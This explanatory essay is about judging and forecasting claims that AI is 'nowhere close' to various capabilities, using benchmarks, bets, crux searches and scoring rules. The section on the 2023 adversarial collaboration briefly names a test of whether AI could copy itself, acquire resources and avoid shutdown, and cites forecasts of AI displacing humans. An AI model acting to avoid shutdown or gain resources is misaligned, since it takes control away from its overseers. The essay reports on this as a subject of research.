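The 16-minute figure and METR's hours differ partly because they are based on different people's working speeds. An expert in a field can finish some tasks up to ten times faster than the generally skilled people METR times, as Naam acknowledges. At that extreme, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes would take METR's people 160 minutes, not far from the 3.1 hours METR measured in the spring. A task that takes the researcher a month would take them up to ten months, so "a month-long task" is ambiguous unless the speaker says who would be doing it.

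### Two gaps that closed quickly

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments in which an AI must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of these environments. When each test appeared, the best models scored close to zero.

| Test | Date | Best score | Conditions |
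|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | original 50 problems |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | September 2026 | 97.6% | corrected set of 43 problems |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | at release, as later revised |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | 30.2% | verified by ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 62.7% | ARC Prize's standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 99.9% | harness using OpenAI's context features |

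GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, achieved all three September scores. It then solved the only Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

The first and last FrontierMath scores aren't strictly comparable. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June revision that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so models may have lost marks in 2025 for correct answers. The effect is small compared with the gain. Even if models couldn't have scored on 42% of Tier 4 problems, a score of 5% on the whole set would be only about 9% on the sound problems.

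ARC-AGI-3 scores are harder to interpret because they also depend on the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation treats 62.7% as the score to compare with other models. The 99.9% score came on the same day from a harness that used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view, so it would be wrong to report the difference as progress over time. The higher score may still be more useful for judging whether an AI product could solve these games, because buyers get the software as well as the model.

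A person who said in March 2026 that AI was nowhere close to solving ARC-AGI-3 was right about the gap. If she meant that solving it would take years, she had no measured rate of progress to base that on, because the test was new. Scores near zero are an especially poor guide to how long progress will take. If every game requires the same skill, such as remembering what happened 50 moves ago, a model will fail nearly all of them until it gains that skill, and then may pass most of them at once.

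### A gap that looked small

Self-driving cars were the opposite case. In 2007 six driverless vehicles finished a 60-mile course through a mock town in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. By 2010 Google's test cars had covered 140,000 miles of public road with only occasional human control. In 2012 Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said ordinary people would be able to experience such cars within five years.

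Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. In February 2026 it said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. That is a substantial business, and it has probably grown since, but Americans make hundreds of millions of car trips a day. Nearly two decades after the mock town, most people still can't order a driverless car where they live.

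Percentages made the gap look smaller than it was. A car that makes one serious mistake every 1,000 miles drives 99.9% of its miles properly, so it seems to have only 0.1% to go. But American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. To match them, the car must go 500 times further between mistakes, which is about nine doublings. If each doubling takes a year, the last 0.1% takes nine years. The doubling calculation works here too, as long as it uses the distance between failures instead of the share of miles without one.

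Some of Waymo's delay came from having to map cities, obtain permits and buy cars in each place, so a forecast of "driverless taxis in most large cities" has to allow time for these steps as well as for better driving. ARC-AGI-3 had no such requirements, and a model that failed a game did no harm.

When no trend exists, a listener can use these differences to judge how quickly a gap might close. It is more likely to close quickly if developers can check success automatically, retry easily, and only need the system to work most of the time. If failures are dangerous and the target failure rate is one in a million, closing the gap can take many years even when progress is fast.

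### When a breakthrough is missing

Some sceptics would reject every calculation so far. They think AI lacks something, such as the continual learning Hassabis names, and that its task horizon could double ten more times without bringing that any closer. These sceptics can't extrapolate a trend to the target, but they can still make a forecast by judging how many breakthroughs are missing, how likely each is to arrive in a given year, and whether researchers can look for them all at once or need one before they can find the next.

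Suppose each breakthrough has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year once researchers are in a position to look for it. If they can look for all $k$ at once, and success with one tells us nothing about the others, the chance of having all of them within $t$ years is

$$P = \left(1-0.9^{t}\right)^{k}$$

If they must come in order, with at most one a year, it is the chance of at least $k$ successes in $t$ tries:

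$$P = 1-\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\binom{t}{j}\,0.1^{j}\,0.9^{t-j}$$

| Breakthroughs missing | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| Two, in parallel | 17% | 42% | 77% |
| Two, in order | 8% | 26% | 61% |
| Three, in parallel | 7% | 28% | 68% |
| Three, in order | 1% | 7% | 32% |

"We still need two breakthroughs" is therefore a weaker claim than it sounds. If each breakthrough has a 10% chance of happening each year, the median wait for both is about 12 years if they can be pursued in parallel and 17 if one must come first. Someone who uses the phrase to mean 50 years must also think that each breakthrough is much less likely than 10% a year, or that a long period of engineering will follow. If building a working system takes three years after the last breakthrough, the chance of having it within ten years is the chance of making both breakthroughs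 within seven, which is 15% if one must come first.

The 10% is the hardest number to justify. A sceptic could start from the rate of past breakthroughs. If she counts the neural networks that transformed image recognition in 2012, the transformer design behind language models in 2017 and the reasoning models of 2024, she gets three in about 15 years, or one every five years. She should lower that rate for a particular breakthrough named in advance, since researchers may find something else first, and raise it if far more people are now looking for that breakthrough. Someone who thinks those three were minor improvements will start from a lower rate, so she and an optimist will disagree partly about what counts as a breakthrough.

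The breakthroughs may also be connected, which the table leaves out. AI that speeds up research would make all of them more likely, and a collapse in funding would delay all of them. When people search for them in parallel, such links make the breakthroughs more likely to arrive close together.

She should also allow for being wrong about the missing pieces. Say she is 75% sure that two are needed, in order, and thinks that otherwise existing methods have a 90% chance of reaching the target within ten years. Her overall chance within ten years is

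$$0.75 \times 0.26 + 0.25 \times 0.90 \approx 0.42$$

compared with 26% if she were certain. More than half of the 42% comes from the possibility that nothing is missing. If she wants to defend a very low number for the next decade, she has to be very sure of her diagnosis, and her view of how fast breakthroughs arrive matters less.

### Does progress elsewhere count?

The case for a missing piece rests largely on what companies can train AI to do. With reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever worked, so developers need a quick way to tell success from failure, such as running tests on code. *A Bear Case*, a sceptic's set of predictions, says this method will not generalise meaningfully beyond areas where answers are easy to check. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* makes a related argument that getting good at most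 things takes practice, that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things, and that in many cases the data don't exist. Automated researchers couldn't simply invent the data, because they would have no way to judge success at tasks they didn't yet understand.

If that is right, faster progress in mathematics is little evidence of faster progress in, for example, running a school well. A head teacher takes several years to learn whether a decision was good, and can't try it a thousand times. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, but notes that these mostly cover programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

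Work on AI itself gives the sceptics some support. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up a small language model's training, which volunteers had already made very fast. METR compared what each model and a person would have to spend for the same improvement. People were better value above a budget that ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI ideas could in principle be used, but many weren't very original.

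Optimists reply that people have announced such barriers before, and several fell without a new kind of AI. Anyone who thought that research-level mathematics or games with unknown rules needed a new paradigm was proved wrong within months, as successive versions of existing language models mastered them. A sceptic can answer that neither was the barrier she meant, because both tests had clear right answers. That is fair if she said so beforehand. If she names a new barrier each time one falls, her claim that something is missing explains nothing, because no result could count against it.

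METR's most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing the disputed part. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added longer tasks and some that call for judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR now rates newer models "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

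A sceptic can point out that none of the designs has been useful yet, and an optimist can point to the improvement in a single year. If better judgment requires an idea nobody has had yet, METR's staff should still be rejecting nearly all of the designs in November 2027, but if judgment improves with the same training as other skills, they should be using some of them by then.

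## Writing questions that can settle a disagreement

A sceptic and an optimist could almost settle their dispute by checking whether METR's staff use AI-designed evaluations in November 2027. The prediction that they will use "some of them" has a date, and somebody will know the answer. But "some" could mean one design or twenty, METR might not publish the answer, and its staff might use a design only after rewriting most of it. Each side could then claim to have been right. Good wording can prevent that, but the two should first check that their predictions differ.

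### Checking that there is a disagreement

The simplest check is to compare two people's probability distributions for when the same capability will arrive. For example, both might forecast when AI will be able to do every desk job as well as a good professional, at a similar cost.

| By the end of | Sceptic | Opponent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1% | 15% | 14 points |
| 2030 | 5% | 40% | 35 points |
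| 2035 | 20% | 70% | 50 points |
| 2040 | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| 2060 | 75% | 92% | 17 points |

They disagree most about 2035. They mostly agree about whether such AI will ever exist, so debating that question would not expose their disagreement. If their forecasts had differed by only five percentage points at every date, they would have no dispute about timing worth settling, and any remaining disagreement would be about something else, such as what governments should do.

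### What the wording has to include

Resolution criteria need an event, a threshold, a source, a deadline, a judge and a rule for edge cases. The prediction about METR could become a proper question like this:

| Part | Loose version | Version that can resolve |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI designs useful evaluations | METR tests a released model with an evaluation that an AI designed from a written brief |
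| Threshold | "some of them" | At least three evaluations, with staff rewriting no more than a tenth of each |
| Source | METR's staff | A report on METR's website |
| Deadline | November 2027 | METR publishes the report by 30 November 2027 |
| Judge | Nobody | A person both sides accept, whose decision is final |
| Edge cases | None | If METR closes or stops publishing such reports, the question is void |

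Each choice can favour one side. Using a published report as the source helps the sceptic, because the question resolves "no" if METR uses ten AI designs but never reports it. The two could instead let the judge ask METR directly, though METR might not reply. They are unlikely to find perfectly neutral wording, but they can agree which side it favours before they give their probabilities, and allow for that.

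Decision analysts check a question's wording with the clairvoyance test. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows every future fact but can't read your mind could answer it without asking what you meant. "Will AI replace programmers by 2030?" fails because the clairvoyant would know every company's payroll and who or what wrote every line of code, but would still have to ask what "replace" means. "Will the US Bureau of Labor Statistics report half as many programmers for 2030 as for 2025?" is better, but the clairvoyant might still ask which programmers you meant, because the Bureau counts computer programmers and software developers separately.

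A question can pass this test and still be useless. An ordinary judge could not tell whether some company secretly has a model that does a lawyer's whole job, though the clairvoyant could. A question about the price of memory chips in 2028 might be clear but change nobody's mind about AGI.

### Two questions that caused trouble

Metaculus has a long-running question about when somebody will announce the first "weakly general AI". To qualify, a single system must pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots. It must also score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about pronouns. For example, in "The lorry couldn't go under the bridge because it was too low", the reader has to work out that "it" is the bridge. The system must do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section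 of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams. Finally, it must learn the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

These conditions looked sensible when the question opened in 2020, but they have since run into different problems. Language models reached the SAT score within a few years, but companies train them on so much of the web that the training data almost certainly includes more than ten SAT exams. A rule meant to prevent memorising could therefore disqualify a model that easily reaches the score. The Loebner contest last took place in 2019, so someone has to decide which other Turing tests are similar enough to count. AI companies also have little commercial reason to have a general model play the Atari game for 100 hours.

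The question can't resolve until one system meets all four conditions, so Metaculus's date for "weakly general AI" is partly a forecast of whether anyone will bother to test a system on an old video game and how a moderator will interpret the SAT rule. The question needed a judge who could replace a condition that no longer measured anything useful.

*Introducing LEAP*, which presented the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. It reported that the average expert gave the slow scenario a 28% chance and the rapid one 23%. A critic objected that there was no option below "slow", even though that scenario already had AI doing parts of many jobs, from customer service to research assistance. Someone who expected AI to stall had to assign that probability to the slow scenario.

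A grantmaker who had recommended funding for the institute replied that panelists only had to choose the closest match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He acknowledged that an option for progress slower than all three scenarios might have helped. The critic thought the "slow" scenario described AGI or something close to it, whereas the grantmaker thought it described AI that helps with those jobs without replacing anyone.

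The institute also conceded that it had reported the figures as the chances of the scenarios themselves, when they concerned which scenario would match reality best, and it promised a correction. The critic suspected a further mistake, because the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030. A respondent who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" and 45% "moderate" should answer 30% for "rapid", even though she is certain that it won't come first. A clairvoyant could easily answer this question, but one participating forecaster admitted misreading it.

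### Why a distant question settles little

Suppose the sceptic and her opponent have written a flawless question about desk work, with a deadline at the end of 2030. She gives it 5% and he gives it 40%. A listener who can't decide which of them understands AI better can use the result to update the odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{result according to the sceptic})}{P(\text{result according to the opponent})}$$

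If the AI doesn't arrive, the ratio is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6 to 1 in the sceptic's favour, and the listener, starting from even odds, would end up 61% confident in the sceptic. If it does arrive, the ratio is 0.40/0.05, or 8 to 1 in her opponent's favour, and the listener would end up 89% confident in the opponent.

Non-arrival is also the more likely result, with a 77.5% chance if the two forecasts are averaged. The listener will therefore probably wait until the end of 2030 and move only from 50% to 61%. The opponent could also fairly reply that he had always said non-arrival was more likely than not.

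A deadline of 2035, where the gap is widest, would be more informative. If the AI hasn't arrived by then, the listener would be 73% confident in the sceptic, and if it has, he would be 78% confident in her opponent. But a student choosing a career, or a ministry planning training places, can't wait that long.

It is better to find several questions that resolve earlier and on which the two people differ. If the questions are unrelated, four results that each favoured the sceptic by 1.6 to 1 would together favour her by about 6 to 1, raising a listener's confidence that she is right from 50% to 86%. If all four depend on whether one company's next model is any good, together they provide little more evidence than one result would.

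In April 2022, *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* offered to bet up to $1,000 against short timelines, using a list of such milestones. One was a score above 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. The offer was an even bet that no more than one of the milestones would be reached by the start of 2026. For a 2030 deadline, the people making the offer wanted odds of 3 to 1 in their favour, so they weren't claiming that they would probably win that bet.

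### What won't AI do in two years?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found another way to get short-term forecasts from sceptics. In 2017 he described a conference where a panel of eminent AI researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He had asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do in the next two years.

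After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named a robot putting away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named the Winograd schemas, on which systems then scored between 50% and 60%, and said no technique would get 80% or 90% within two years. A few months later there was a breakthrough on the schemas, though it fell short of 80%.

Yudkowsky concluded that the panelists' confidence wasn't based on a real model. He argued that if they knew what would be impossible after ten more years of research, they should have had predictions ready about the next two years, which are much easier to make.

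That was too harsh. To answer him, a panelist had to consider everything AI couldn't yet do, pick the easiest thing that would still be out of reach, and guess whether "very confident" meant 90% or 99%. Hassabis was present, so naming a feat might have prompted DeepMind to attempt it. A long-range forecast also doesn't always imply short-range ones. Someone who thinks AGI needs an undiscovered idea can still expect machines to keep beating people at games and exams until somebody finds it.

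The question is still useful, because the dishwasher and the schemas were far easier to check than "very far off". It works better if the speaker has a week to think and knows what probability to aim for. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra chose two tasks in each of five areas for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do the first by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for the second, harder one. She reviewed them in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

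| Area | About 80% likely | By mid-August | About 20% likely | By mid-August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Organising | A child's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | A wedding with 100 guests | Clearly not done |
| Video | A fairly coherent four-minute film | Close | A ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
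| Game design | A passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | A ten-hour text adventure as good as one she admires | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Overall, she judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

The doubtful cases show where her wording needed work. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, with software-checked proofs. But several people told her that agents couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper. She had mostly been thinking of the mathematics, so she counted the forecast as beaten "in spirit". She also couldn't tell whether AI was unable to organise the party or nobody had thought it worth the trouble and expense. A rule allowing the judge to run a trial would have settled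 that.

Cotra also points out that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them disproportionately easy for AI. Forecasting questions have the same problem, because the clearest ones tend to cover easily checked work, at which AI improves fastest. A sceptic who expects slow progress at running schools or settling family disputes should insist on at least one question that needs a human judge, even if its wording is less exact.

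### Gold medals and hardest problems

Yudkowsky looked for an early disagreement again in November 2021, in a written exchange with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. They found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual six-problem contest for school pupils. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out both forecasts, which covered the contests up to 2025.

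| An AI built before the contest | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins a gold medal | 8% | at least 16% | Yes, in 2025 |
| Solves the hardest problem | 4% | no forecast | No |

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that Google and OpenAI both announced in July 2025 that experimental models had solved the same five problems, just enough for gold. Both models failed on problem 6, which counted as the hardest under Christiano's wording. The results made Yudkowsky's forecast the better one on gold medals, while Christiano's 4% for the hardest problem also looked sensible. We can't compare the two men on that problem because Yudkowsky never gave a probability for it.

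Christiano had worked out beforehand how much evidence a gold medal would provide. He took Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16% and his own as 8%, so a gold medal would favour Yudkowsky by 0.16/0.08, or 2 to 1. No gold would favour Christiano by only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 to 1. After the gold medal, a listener who began at 50% should therefore have been 67% confident in Yudkowsky. The change is modest because Yudkowsky had also thought the medal unlikely. A commenter who had said 30% made a better forecast than either of them.

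He also said how a gold medal might change his larger forecast, which is good practice with any crux. His chance of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%. That implies how he should have reacted to no medal. If $x$ is his forecast after no medal, then

$$0.08 \times 40\% + 0.92 \times x = 25\%$$

which makes $x$ about 24%. On his own figures, then, he was very likely to learn almost nothing and had a small chance of learning a lot.

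The result was less informative about the dispute behind the bet. Christiano warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about theorem proving, a field he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky had argued over other subjects, such as whether the world economy would double within four years before AI ended the world. Christiano was willing to bet on that, but Yudkowsky could have collected only when the end was plainly near. When the Olympiad result came in, one reader said he had lost track of what the two had disagreed about. Epoch AI also thought the contest was weak evidence about AI progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was far harder than any it had solved.

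The wording nearly caused trouble in several places. Christiano's forecast required an AI built before the contest, while Yudkowsky had referred to the "technical capability existing by end of 2025". Traders in the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued over whether a new model could count if it won gold on the 2024 problems. One said it could if it had never seen the problems, but another objected that it hadn't been built before the 2024 contest. Christiano agreed with the stricter reading and said that by then he would consider only the 2025 contest. The market resolved in December 2025, almost five months after the companies' announcements, once he had confirmed the result.

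The forecasts also grew out of an existing challenge whose rules required developers to release the AI openly before the contest. Yudkowsky dismissed this requirement as a "foolish little real-world obstacle", and the final forecasts left it out. If they had kept it, the 2025 gold medals would not have counted, because neither company had released its model.

"Hardest problem" proved ambiguous in 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems reached the standard of a silver medal. Most people would have said that AI had solved the hardest problem, because the systems solved problem 6, which only five contestants had managed. But Christiano had committed in advance to a rule that counted problem 3 instead if it was about combinatorics and problem 6 was about algebra. Both conditions held that year, and the systems had failed on problem 3. They had also taken up to three days on some problems, according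 to *AI achieves silver-medal standard*, while contestants get four and a half hours for each set of three. Christiano had said he would rather choose the hardest problem after seeing the problems, but thought it better to commit to a rule. The rule sacrificed some common sense, but it prevented him from picking whichever problem suited him.

### Twenty-two people look for a crux

Yudkowsky and Christiano came across the Olympiad in the middle of an argument, but people can also search for cruxes systematically. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) provides prompts for doing this. They are meant for language models, but two people could also follow them by listing four to eight smaller questions on which the main one depends, keeping those on which reasonable forecasters would disagree, and stating each as a neutral question with two answers that contradict each other.

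To test a candidate question, each person needs to give three forecasts: the chance of a "yes", the chance of the larger event if the answer is "yes", and the chance of that event if the answer is "no". For example, the sceptic and her opponent might consider whether an AI agent will have kept a small firm's accounts for six months by the end of 2027, with no more mistakes than a bookkeeper would make.

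| | Sceptic | Opponent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent succeeds | 20% | 70% | |
| AI that does all desk work by 2035, as things stand | 20% | 70% | 50 points |
| The same, if the agent succeeds | 40% | 79% | 39 points |
| The same, if it fails | 15% | 49% | 34 points |

This would be an excellent crux, since either answer removes more than a fifth of the disagreement. The figures are also consistent, because each person's last two forecasts, weighted by the probabilities that person gives to success and failure, average to their present forecast.

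Real cruxes seem to be much weaker. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a search for them in April and May 2023. The 22 participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, and the other eleven were concerned experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

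In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of this small change owed little to debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to the attention policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after GPT-4's release. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't why they still disagreed.

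The two groups looked for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their minds. The best one for bringing them together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a demonstration would move them, and the concerned group would be reassured if several more years passed without one. But for the median pair of opponents, the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, a reduction of about 5%.

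The groups were mostly unsure about different things. The concerned participants' best questions tended to be about alignment research, and the sceptics' about lethal technologies and AI seeking power. Some answers could widen the disagreement. A serious AI accident, for example, might convince one person that the technology is uncontrollable and another that governments will now regulate it properly. Rosenberg and colleagues call a question expected to have this effect a "divergent crux". For each group, one highly informative question was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030, but the answer wouldn't help an outsider decide who is right.

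The 5% figure comes from a small group chosen because its members disagreed, and it concerns catastrophe rather than timelines. Progress in many AI capabilities was a weak crux for them, perhaps partly because the sceptics and the concerned participants both already expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed much more about what would follow. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics.

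Two people who disagree about when AI will be able to do office work may get more from near-term questions, because their disagreement is about progress at that work. Even so, one answer is unlikely to end the argument. As the institute points out, if a single question could greatly reduce a disagreement, people would probably disagree less already.

### Betting on ten tasks

Another way to get a firm forecast is to ask for a bet. On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, made one with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and they bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of them by the end of that year. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

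The tasks include following the plot of a new film and answering questions about a new novel. AI must also write reliable short biographies and sound legal briefs, master almost any new video game within hours, and produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert. The hardest tasks are writing Pulitzer-worthy books, writing Oscar-worthy screenplays, making Nobel-worthy discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Robotics is excluded. Both men agreed in advance that success at eight tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence, so neither can easily dismiss the result as irrelevant.

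At these odds, Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000. If he cares only about the money, the bet is worth taking if he thinks the chance of success is above

$$\frac{20{,}000}{20{,}000+2{,}000} \approx 91\%$$

Marcus should accept at any probability below that. He could think AI will probably manage eight tasks and still find the bet attractive, which is why a later note warns readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. A bet only bounds what each person believes. To learn more about Marcus's view, someone would have to offer him steadily worse terms until he refused.

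Even the bound assumes that people bet for the money. Marcus and Brundage promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charities. Brundage may also have valued the publicity, or the chance to hold a well-known critic to a definite forecast. Other people refuse good bets because they dislike gambling or can't spare the cash. Long bets also tie up money, which traders in the Olympiad market complained about. And someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe has little reason to want winnings that would arrive just before it.

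Marcus and Brundage were careful about some edge cases. Judges are to decide whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, which Marcus and Brundage suggest means about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so AI doesn't lose a task merely because no company saw a reason to try it. They also clarified two of the tasks after criticism. The biographies and obituaries must match those in the *New York Times*, and the mathematics task now requires AI to correctly translate all of 20 papers from different fields. The limit on how much background reading each paper may require is still listed as "N [TBA]".

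On the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, though such forecasts can change quickly when new models appear. The bet runs until the end of 2027, and the judges may take months after that to decide.

The outcome may depend a lot on the judges' taste. Even if AI manages the other seven tasks, Brundage still needs one of the three that involve a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. A clairvoyant could tell the judges whether an AI's novel will win a Pulitzer Prize, but not whether an overlooked novel deserved one. The judges, whom both men must approve, have broad discretion to decide that.

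Numerical thresholds can let one side claim victory early. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a bet of $5,000 against $25,000 that runs until the end of 2026. Early that year, the man betting against a crash decided that the result was already certain because of AI companies' revenues, and he asked to be paid. The two sides can avoid arguing about when a result is certain enough by agreeing at the start whether the bet may end before its deadline.

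## Judging "nowhere close" claims made in the past

Marcus and Brundage agreed on terms before they bet, so their judges will know what to look for. Most people who have called something "nowhere close" didn't specify terms, and anyone who checks the remark years later already knows what happened. To judge the remark fairly, they have to decide what the speaker meant without relying on the outcome.

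### Asking readers what the speaker meant

The judge should first write down the exact words, the date, the audience and the surrounding sentences. A recording or transcript is better than a news report, because reporters shorten what people say. The audience matters because a roboticist talking to investors about next year's products may have a different period in mind from one talking to a pensions conference.

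Several readers can then say what probability the words imply. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) tried this on 14 documents about subjects such as Iran, Sudan and terrorism. Nine came from the private intelligence company Stratfor, three came from the defence publisher Jane's, and two were declassified extracts from US National Intelligence Estimates.

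The researchers listed 237 events forecast in the documents, keeping the original wording even when it was vague. Readers recorded how likely they interpreted each document as saying each event was, regardless of their own views. If a document gave no time period, the researchers supplied one. Other people, who never saw the documents, then checked whether the events had happened.

Three people read all 14 documents. For the 201 events to which all three gave a figure, their intraclass correlation was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement. One reader's figures averaged 71% and another's 62%, so some people read more confidence than others into the same words. When two raters both gave a firm answer about whether an event had happened, they agreed 79% of the time.

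The inferred probabilities were still informative. For the 187 events with a verdict, they differed from how often the events happened by about 11 percentage points on average. For example, 80% of the events that readers put at about 90% took place. Lehner and colleagues compare the 11-point average with a gap of roughly 15 points in Tetlock's studies, where experts gave their own numbers.

The readers read 11 of the documents years after the events, so they may have known the outcomes. Results were no worse for the three documents they read in advance, which suggests that hindsight didn't inflate the scores. Three documents is a small sample, though, and hindsight is probably a bigger problem with famous AI results. Few people can read an old remark about chatbots without thinking of ChatGPT. Hiding which capability the speaker meant wouldn't help, because readers need to know that to interpret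 "close". It is best to collect readers' figures before anyone knows the outcome.

Lehner and colleagues averaged the readers' figures even when they differed widely. One intelligence estimate described Turkey as determined to eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. Three readers took the document to imply a 70%, 50% and 30% chance that Turkey would do so by July 2009. The average of 50% hides their disagreement about whether the document called this likely or unlikely. With a phrase as loose as "nowhere close", it is safer to report the spread and score the claim only if the readers roughly agree.

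Suppose a mathematician said in 2016 that computers were nowhere close to a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Five readers who have somehow missed the news since then might infer these probabilities:

| Gold medal by the end of | Readers' figures | Spread | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 5% | 4 points | No |
| 2026 | 3%, 10%, 15%, 30%, 40% | 37 points | Yes, in 2025 |
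| 2036 | 10%, 30%, 50%, 60%, 80% | 70 points | Yes, in 2025 |

If the judge requires the figures to fall within 15 points of each other, only the forecast for 2021 counts, and the mathematician was right. Someone who cites the 2025 medal as evidence against her is scoring a forecast that readers can't agree she made. The 15-point limit is arbitrary, so the judge should choose it before scoring anything.

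### The Brier score

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score. For $N$ forecasts, it is

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

Imagine a sceptic who said that five capabilities were nowhere close. Readers agree that she gave each about a 5% chance of arriving within ten years, and one of them did arrive. Her score is

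$$\frac{4 \times 0.05^2 + 0.95^2}{5} \approx 0.18$$

A rival who gave each capability a 20% chance scores 0.16, which is slightly better. The sceptic was more accurate on four of the five, but her larger error on the fifth outweighed that advantage. The Brier score penalises confident mistakes heavily, but people still do best on average by stating the probability they believe. Lehner and colleagues averaged the size of the errors without squaring them. On that measure, someone who is 70% sure does best by claiming to be 100% sure.

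The result also depends on what readers thought the speaker meant, and when their interpretations differ widely, the score mostly reflects those interpretations. When a capability arrives, the speaker scores 0.96 if readers took the claim to mean a 2% chance, and 0.36 if they took it to mean 40%.

### Rodney Brooks marks his own predictions

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, has done much of this work for his own predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every January until 2050. He labels each prediction "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, or "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. His theme was how long it takes an idea to reach wide use. In his original post, quoted in an Arizona Daily Star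 column, he wrote that "Having ideas is easy", that making them real is hard, and that deploying them at scale is harder still.

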